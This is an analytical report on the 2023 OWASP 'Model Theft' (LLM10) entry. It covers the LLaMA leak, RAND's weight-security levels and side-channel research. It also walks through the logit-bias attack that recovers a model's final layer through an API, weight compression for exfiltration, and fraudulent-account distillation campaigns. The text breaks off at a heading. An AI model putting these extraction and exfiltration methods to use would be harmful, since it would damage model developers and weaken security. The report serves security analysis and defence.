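# Model Theft (LLM10) in the 2023 OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications

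## What the 2023 entry says and how it came about

"Model Theft" (LLM10) was the last entry in the 2023 OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a list of security risks for people who build software on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The entry covers the unauthorized copying of a proprietary model. Its examples range from a hacker who breaks in and takes the model's files to a customer who collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation.

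The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that works to improve software security, mainly through open-source projects and local chapters. It began in December 2001. Its Top 10 lists describe the most serious risks in a field, with examples and countermeasures for each. The original list covered web applications, and its readers were developers, most of whom knew little about securing a website. The lists are not binding, and OWASP calls the one for language models a "standard awareness document".

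The 2023 entry uses the word "theft" both for taking a model's weights and for misusing its API. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the plan of the network) can run the model on their own machines, modify it, and keep using it whether or not the developer agrees. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights on their own servers and offer an API, an interface through which customers send prompts and get outputs back. API customers never see the weights, and the company can charge for each request, slow a customer down or close the account.

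### From a weekend draft to version 1.1

The list was the idea of Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the software company Contrast Security. In the spring of 2023 he found plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organized work on language models. Wilson describes what he did next in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly handbook. He had ChatGPT summarize the papers he had collected, showed it some entries from the web list, and asked it to draft a Top 10 in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first OWASP Top 10, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it, and Williams encouraged him. This version 0.1 took one weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. On 23 May OWASP (2023) announced the project, arguing that applications built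 on language models have different security needs from standard web applications.

Model theft was not in that first draft, where the closest item was "data leakage". *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* (Chopskie, 2023) reproduces the draft's ten items, but under the wrong version number. The list starts with prompt injection (crafted text that makes a model depart from its instructions) and ends with training data poisoning.

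Five weeks after the launch, OWASP (2023) announced version 0.5, which kept half of the original entries and replaced the rest. A group of more than 370 people, over 100 of them active, worked on it. OWASP (2023) put Insecure Plugins at number ten in this version, and again no entry covered theft, though two touched on it. The Data Leakage entry includes a warning that a model may reveal "proprietary algorithms" in its responses, but this concerns accidental disclosure of secrets, not theft of the model. The Supply Chain entry includes advice to train models to "help detect extraction queries", without explaining what such queries extract. That advice later appeared nearly word for word in the Model Theft entry.

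Model Theft itself arrived with version 0.9, the release candidate that came out between version 0.5 on 1 July and version 1.0 on 1 August. Wilson's introduction to it, published by OWASP (2023), explains that the team had merged two of the 0.5 entries and added a vulnerability that had "just missed" the earlier list. He does not name them, but the two lists side by side settle it: Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins became Insecure Plugin Design, and Model Theft took the free place. (The new entry carries a first-publication date of 1 July, which looks like a leftover from the template, since the list of that date does not contain it.)

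The 0.9 text had eight examples. In one, an attacker rents out cheap graphics processors and copies the models that customers run on them. One of the attack scenarios also involved an untrustworthy host, with criminals coercing an employee of the hosting platform into spying on a model as it ran. Neither case is in version 1.0. OWASP (2023) also merged the example about a misconfigured server into the one about intrusion, leaving six examples, and added a supply-chain scenario and a recommendation to use watermarks. I think dropping the rented-hardware example is a real loss for readers, because it was the only example whose victim was a small firm without its own server room.

 

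Version 1.1, which this report follows, came out on 16 October 2023. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led the revision, which dealt with 35 suggestions from the community. The Model Theft entry hardly changed. It gained one reference link and one recommended control, a central register of models.

### What counts as theft

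The final text, OWASP's *LLM10*, defines the risk as "the unauthorized access and exfiltration of LLM models" by malicious actors or advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, patient hacking groups that often work for a state. The risk arises when someone compromises a proprietary model, physically steals it, copies it, or extracts its weights and parameters "to create a functional equivalent".

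OWASP says model theft can cause financial loss, damage the owner's brand and competitive position, and lead to unauthorized use of the model or access to sensitive information inside it. It also says an attacker with a private copy can test hostile inputs on it undetected, then attack the original with the ones that work.

Six "common examples" follow the definition:

1. An attacker exploits a weakness in a company's infrastructure, such as a misconfigured network, and gets into the repository where it keeps its models.
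2. A disgruntled employee leaks the model or related files.
3. An attacker queries the API with carefully crafted inputs and collects enough outputs to create a shadow model, a substitute trained on what the target produced.
4. An attacker gets past the model's input filters, performs a side-channel attack, and harvests weights and architecture information.
5. An attacker sends a large number of prompts on a particular topic and uses the answers to fine-tune (train further) another model. OWASP calls this model extraction.
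6. An attacker has the target generate synthetic training data, a method known as self-instruct, and fine-tunes another model on it until the two behave much alike. OWASP calls this functional model replication.

A seventh case appears only among the attack scenarios: a security failure in the supply chain leaks proprietary information about the model.

The fourth example oddly links a side-channel attack to getting past input filters. A side channel is information that leaks from how a computation runs, such as its timing, power use or memory access, and someone who measures a chip's power use has no input filter to get past. Version 0.9's example of a coerced hosting employee was closer to the usual meaning of the term.

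For the fifth example, OWASP warns that vague prompts yield useless outputs, that some answers will be invented, and that the attacker gets only "a partial model" because a complete replica is impossible. That phrase can mislead, because the attacker gets a different model that imitates the target on one topic, not part of the target's weights. OWASP says the sixth example "bypasses the limitations" of the fifth. It plausibly reduces the labour of writing prompts, since the target produces the training material. It is less clear how it helps with invented answers, which would go into the synthetic data along with the good ones. OWASP also concedes that the research behind this example, for which it cites Stanford's Alpaca model, was not an attack.

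Sorted by what the thief ends up with, the cases look like this:

| Case | What the thief ends up with | Access needed | Where evidence would turn up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion | The weights | A way into the company's systems | The company's access and transfer logs |
| Insider leak | The weights or related files | A job with the right permissions | Logs of permitted access, or the leaked files |
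| Side channel | Weights or architecture details, possibly only some | A way to observe the computation | Possibly nowhere, if the attacker only measures |
| Supply-chain failure | Unspecified "model information" | A weak point at a supplier | The supplier's records |
| Shadow model | An imitation | An API account | Query logs |
| Extraction by many prompts | An imitation on one topic | An API account | Query logs |
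| Functional replication | A broader imitation | An API account | Query logs, or a rival model that behaves suspiciously alike |

Three of the six common examples do not involve taking weights, and they fit the definition badly. A customer who saves the API's answers has exfiltrated text that the company sent them, and the imitation model's weights come from the customer's own training run.

After an intrusion, the company can find and close the point of entry, and it can show that the intruder had no right of access. An insider did have that right, so the company has to examine what they did with the files. An API customer's requests may each have been legitimate, so the company has to argue from the pattern of requests or from what the customer built afterwards. Its remedies against the customer are commercial, such as limiting or closing the account and enforcing its terms of use. These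 remedies would not help with leaked weights, which keep working for anyone who downloaded them.

An imitation mainly hurts the developer through lost sales. Stolen weights can also expose people whose private information the model memorized. A good enough copy, whether imitated or stolen, can help an attacker prepare prompt injections against other users of the original.

### Controls, references and rank

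OWASP recommends nine controls. Four protect the places where models are stored and deployed: strict access controls and authentication, the central register, regular audits of access logs, and automated deployment with approval steps. Another limits what the model can reach on the network, and a sixth reduces prompt injection that might lead to side-channel attacks. Two address extraction: rate limits and filters on the API, and adversarial training to help detect extraction queries, which OWASP pairs, a little oddly, with tighter physical security. The last is watermarking, which adds a hidden mark that can help an owner recognize its model later. The full document (OWASP, 2023) also includes eight reference links. Two are news reports on the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, and one leads to the "ML Model Access" page of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The others are the side-channel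 paper *I Know What You See*, two papers on model extraction (*D-DAE* and *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks*), Stanford's page on Alpaca, and a KDnuggets article on watermarking.

The list of controls shows signs of hasty editing. It describes access control as particularly relevant to "the first three common examples". This made sense in version 0.9, where those examples were intrusion, the insider and the misconfigured server. For version 1.0, the team merged two of them, which moved the shadow model up to third place, but left the remark unchanged. Restricting access to the model repository would not stop someone who builds a shadow model using only the public API.

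Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team ranked the entries by criticality, which it judged by a vulnerability's sophistication and its relevance to how people use language models. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, explained that prompt injection came first because it affects every user of every model, while insecure plugins matter only to those who add plugins. By that reasoning, Model Theft, in tenth place, belongs near the bottom, because Wilson meant the list for developers who embed language models in their own applications, and many of them rent a model from someone else and have no weights of their own that could be stolen.

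The ranking rests entirely on expert judgment. The group had nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active. Team members wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The Model Theft entry gives no count of thefts, no estimate of how likely one is, and no figure for any company's losses. The closest it comes is a scenario in which a hypothetical theft causes "significant financial harm".

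Wilson acknowledged the gap in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap between app sec* (2023), where he promised more rigorous data on the likelihood and severity of the risks and expected it to change what was on the list. Some months later, Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* quoted him on why progress was slow. Other OWASP lists draw on sources such as CVE records, the public catalogue of known software flaws, but those records turned out to suit language models poorly. They suit model theft worse than most risks, since a disgruntled employee or a customer who saves answers may steal a model without exploiting a software flaw.

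## Taking the weights by leak, intrusion or side channel

Two of the references in the 2023 entry concern the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, which spread across the internet in March 2023.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 24 February 2023. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the models, but people had to apply for access. It considered applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry research laboratories case by case, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study larger systems.

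The models were strong for their size. LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests, DeepMind's Chinchilla on all but one and Google's PaLM on all but two, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*. The article is one of the entry's two references on the leak.

The other reference, The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), dates the leak to 3 March, a week after Meta announced the model. A user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, which lets people download files from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

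Users also put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Meta filed takedown requests. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would keep its open research practices.

Takedown requests could not remove the copies on people's own machines. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, even the largest model is about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and that the computer scientist Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro. It also reports that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned that version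 into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a US Senate subcommittee for technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the case. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted test environment instead. They also complained that LLaMA would write a scam message that ChatGPT refused to write.

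In their letter, the senators called the release "unrestrained", which is unfair because Meta had required an application and a licence. But they also acknowledged that having the full model allows research that is difficult with closed systems. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta declined to comment on the letter beyond reaffirming its commitment to open science.

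### Was it theft?

Whether the access was unauthorized depends on how the anonymous uploader got the files. If Meta had approved this person, they were entitled to have the files but broke the terms by passing them on. If they had got around the approval process, the access itself was unauthorized, even without a break-in at Meta.

The approval process seems to have been weak. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta gave the model to the man who built the hate-speech chatbot. Another user, shawwn (2023), published an interview with The Verge in which he said he had downloaded the files from Facebook, not 4chan.

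The leak is probably best described as a breach of Meta's terms that poor access control made easy. The people who downloaded the torrent had no licence, so their copying is closer to theft in the everyday sense, although Meta was already giving the files free to anyone it approved.

The case fits the definition's broad wording, which includes copying a proprietary model, but it fits none of the entry's examples well. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's model repository, and there was no API to query. The insider leak comes closest, but that example involves a disgruntled employee, and the people Meta approved were outside researchers. The supply-chain scenario involves a weakness at a supplier, whereas these researchers received the model from Meta.

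Once a company gives valuable weights to outsiders, they are only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps them. Meta could have kept the weights to itself by offering an API instead, but that would have sacrificed the research that the release was meant to support.

### Intruders and insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), covers the threats in the entry's first two examples in much more detail. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", meaning ways to get at the weights or at least closer to them. These fall into nine groups and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The team found real-world uses of the vast majority, though not necessarily against AI companies.

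RAND stresses that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company that guards its main repository well may still lose the model through a less secure copy elsewhere.

RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
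| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers trying targets at random | Access control, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, sign-off by several people, two independent layers of security |
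| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Protection against insiders begins only at level 3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. An employee who needs the weights for work already has a valid password, so the company has to limit what a person with access can do. RAND recommends that staff work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. It also recommends reducing the number of people with access, but the experts disagreed about how far to go. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

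The levels rest on expert judgment, and no one has measured how often a company at a given level loses its weights. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

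### How secure the leading developers are

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which would leave them exposed to state-backed hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3.

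Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a reasonable objection to the exact rating. But in its risk report that August, Anthropic had already said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

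According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), both companies have been recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder or employee stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Besides LLaMA, RAND counts one arguable case of a top model leaking. That model came from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

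In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI's systems, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. That month, US agencies also warned that Chinese companies were extracting the capabilities of American models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, explains that the agencies meant distillation, which uses a model's outputs and doesn't require stolen files.

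The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND points out that the most skilled hacking groups usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Side channels

A side-channel attacker can learn about a model without opening its files. A chip takes longer to compute a large layer of a network than a small one, and it moves more data to and from memory. An attacker who can observe these differences may be able to work out how many layers the network has and roughly how big they are.

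The weights themselves are harder to recover. A circuit's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so an observer who knows the inputs can test which value of a weight best explains the power readings. This takes many measurements because each one is noisy. A large language model has billions of weights, and its processors perform thousands of operations at once, which makes it much harder to isolate the effect of any one weight.

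The only side-channel research that the entry cites, *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018), recovered the image that a network was processing, not the network's weights. The researchers ran the first layer of a small image-recognition network on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, and measured the chip's power use with an oscilloscope. They filtered out the noise, estimated how much power the chip drew in each clock cycle, and inferred the image from those estimates.

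The study covers two kinds of attacker. One can only observe the chip's power use, and recovers the outline of the object by working out which parts of the image are background. The other has first run images of their own through the chip to learn how its power use varies with the pixels, and can recover more detail. The attack achieved a recognition accuracy of up to 89% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

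The attackers needed to know the structure of the first layer, but not the weights. The attacker in OWASP's fourth example wants the architecture as well as the weights, so the paper's attackers start with some of the information that OWASP's attacker is trying to find out. The victim also differs, because the paper is about the privacy of people such as patients whose medical images a network analyses, and the model's owner loses nothing.

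Wei and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider at the hosting company or on the chip's design team, who can attach measuring equipment or hide a monitoring circuit in the hardware. This insider is much like the coerced hosting employee in version 0.9 of the entry.

RAND includes side channels among its 38 attack vectors, but its experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks are. It places the first protections against them at level 4 and the advanced ones, such as adding noise or random delays, at level 5. Since RAND assigned each measure to the lowest level at which the attack becomes feasible, this implies that side channels are mainly a tool of states and that a small company fine-tuning its own model faces more urgent threats.

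### What the storage controls can do

Most of the controls that OWASP recommends for stored models correspond to RAND's levels 1 and 2. They are sensible and fairly cheap, and a company can get many of them from its cloud provider. But by RAND's assessment, they do not reliably stop the disgruntled employee in the entry's second example or the advanced persistent threats in its definition.

**Least privilege** means giving people only the access that their work requires. This leaves fewer accounts worth stealing and fewer employees who could leak the model. It does not stop someone who needs the weights for work from copying them, so RAND adds the copy-resistant interface. It also would not have helped Meta once the files had left the company. Stricter vetting might have helped, but any one of the many recipients could still have uploaded the files.

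The central **model registry** is useful because a company cannot protect copies it does not know about. RAND similarly calls keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other protections. However, OWASP limits its registry to models "used in production", which leaves out copies that researchers use for experiments. OWASP also says that a registry prevents unauthorized access, but the access controls around the registry do that.

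**Network restriction** in the entry means limiting which services and resources the language model can reach. That is sound for an application, but to prevent theft a company also has to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND's level 4 includes a hardware limit on this rate. At one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice.

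That margin shrinks if the thief can compress the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes it easier to smuggle weights out of a data centre. In this example, a tenfold reduction in file size would cut the time to little more than a day. Even before this paper, RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

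Access logs can help a company catch an intruder early or identify the employee behind a leak, but they cannot retrieve weights that have already been taken. In Meta's case, a different watermark in each recipient's copy might at least have identified the source of the leak. OWASP recommends watermarking but doesn't mention this use.

Encryption is missing from the nine controls, though OWASP mentions it in the entry's introduction. RAND calls for encrypted weights from level 1. Its experts also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable. In confidential computing, the hardware protects data while a program is using it, so the machine's owner cannot simply read the weights from memory. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology promising but not ready for production. It would be particularly useful to a small firm that runs its model on rented processors, like the victim in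 the example that OWASP dropped after version 0.9.

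## Copying a model through its API

An API customer gets text back and, on some services, a few probabilities. The customer can use these outputs to try to work out the model's weights, or to train another model to give similar answers. Researchers call both methods "model extraction". OWASP uses the term for the second, although its definition of model theft also mentions extracting weights.

### Recovering the final layer

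Five months after version 1.1 of the list, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could extract some of a model's actual weights through an ordinary API. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI.

The attack exploits the last step of the model's computation. A language model has a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each prompt, it computes a fairly short list of numbers called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, W, to get a raw score (a logit) for every token, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the largest LLaMA model, the hidden vector has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each with its own logit.

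The logits therefore cannot vary freely. Take a toy model with five tokens and two hidden numbers:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
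| the | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the logits. In every row, the logit for C equals the logit for B minus the logit for A, so the third prompt added no new information. Further prompts would add none either, because any pair of hidden numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table of logits therefore has only two independent columns (a rank of 2), however many columns the attacker adds. The attacker can find the hidden size by counting the independent columns, provided that they have collected more columns than there are hidden numbers.

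Columns A and B also reveal the final layer, W, but only "up to a linear transformation". This means that the columns, side by side, equal W multiplied by a matrix the attacker doesn't know, in this case a two-by-two matrix made of the two hidden vectors. More queries won't reveal the matrix, because a model with a transformed final layer, and hidden vectors transformed to compensate, would produce exactly the same logits.

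In a real model, rounding errors blur the pattern, so Carlini and colleagues computed the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop. They tested six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

Commercial APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each one's log probability with that of a fifth token, and subtracted the bias. They could rebuild the logits for a prompt by repeating this across the vocabulary.

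With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. They recovered the whole final layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they extracted only the hidden size, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

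The attack recovers only the final layer, which in the largest LLaMA model would be about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. The rank argument does not apply to the earlier layers because they are nonlinear, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the final layer. That layer alone is not enough to run a model, so the attack falls far short of the "functional equivalent" in OWASP's definition.

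### Alpaca

Imitating a model is much easier. On 13 March 2023, ten days after LLaMA leaked, a Stanford team published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which OWASP cites for its sixth example. The team wanted a model that follows instructions about as well as OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and whose internals academics could study.

They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They gave these to text-davinci-003 as examples and used it to generate 52,000 new instructions with answers, for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight data-centre processors and cost less than $100.

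Five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result is less convincing because the judges had built Alpaca and the test questions came from the same project as the seed examples. Alpaca also seemed to hallucinate more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been true since 1974.

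The $600 also excludes the largest expense, which was Meta's earlier training of the underlying model. That training gave the model broad knowledge of language and the world, and Stanford then used its examples to teach it to respond like an assistant.

OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. The Stanford team gave this as one reason for banning commercial use of Alpaca, together with LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures.

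OWASP concedes that this research was not an attack but doesn't explain what would make the same procedure an attack. If a company repeated Stanford's steps and sold the result as a rival to ChatGPT, it would break OpenAI's terms, but its access to the API could still be legitimate. If it opened accounts under false names because OpenAI had refused to serve it, its access would be unauthorized, which is the test in OWASP's definition. If it paid with stolen cards, it would be committing ordinary theft, and the cardholders would be among the victims.

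Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorization. Alpaca doesn't meet that definition because it was small and public. Purpose alone would be a poor test, because Stanford published its data and a competitor could have downloaded it the next day.

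### How good the copy can be

Early research supported OWASP's view that an attacker gets only a partial copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved a model's style, persona and instruction-following, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing these gaps, which is a reason to distrust comparisons like Alpaca's. The study concluded that companies could protect their lead by training strong base models, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the behaviour trained on top of it.

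Since then, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer, and the written reasoning is useful for training other models. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The larger model, or teacher, writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The experimenter keeps only the examples whose answers match a known correct one, then trains the smaller model, or student, on them. This filter removes many of the invented answers that OWASP expected to hinder an attacker, at least in subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics.

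*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measured one such partial copy on the task of writing summaries. The teacher, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, scored 88.6 on a quality checklist. Training raised the score of its student, which had under a billion parameters, from about 56 to 75.1, closing a little over half of the gap. A second student, whose teacher was the same size but did not reason, improved by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points.

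A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. A 3-billion-parameter student often improved little when taught by the very large DeepSeek-R1. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites 2025 research with similar results, in which small models learned poorly from the reasoning of much stronger ones. These limits are less reassuring when a leading AI company does the copying, because its student is already large and capable.

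OWASP is right that the copy is never complete, but incompleteness is a poor guide to the commercial damage. OWASP's description of a copy as limited to one topic is also out of date. Anthropic says its own experiments show that copied reasoning improves a model across many subjects, and that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either. Anthropic gives no figures for this, and it has an interest in the conclusion.

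### The campaigns of 2026

In a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini show its full reasoning. Google said it had spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name who was behind it, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

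Eleven days later, Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents.

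Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies:

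| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges or conduct disclosed in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
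| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | None | Bought transcripts from data vendors |

These counts do not measure how much any model learned. DeepSeek's total in February was only about three times the size of Alpaca's training set. Some of the later exchanges also served other purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic says both companies collected such exchanges for training, though in Moonshot's case it is sure only that the company saved a portion. Zhipu used Claude partly to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

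Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for the restrictions on chip exports to China that it has long supported. But Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony in April that Elon Musk's xAI had made similar complaints. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a September warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

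The agencies infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is not enough to establish it. Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, that the Chinese companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

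### The argument over the word "theft"

Google calls distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft and, in the same report, a violation of its terms of service. These are different accusations, and theft is harder to establish than breach of contract. OpenAI used the term "free-ride", but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the allegation as theft in the title of *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). A free rider benefits from something without paying a fair share, which need not involve stealing it.

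Alibaba had not responded to the accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered it in June. The newspaper's story, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among the companies that Anthropic accused three months later. In September, China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

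Tian's first point is true, but Anthropic had already conceded it. Its post says that distillation is a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) put the question better when it asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The false accounts, stolen cards and stolen API keys that Anthropic describes are clearly fraud. It is much less clear whether the answers themselves are property that can be stolen, particularly when a customer has paid for them. "Unauthorized distillation" would describe the cases accurately without implying that they are.

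### What the controls on queries can do

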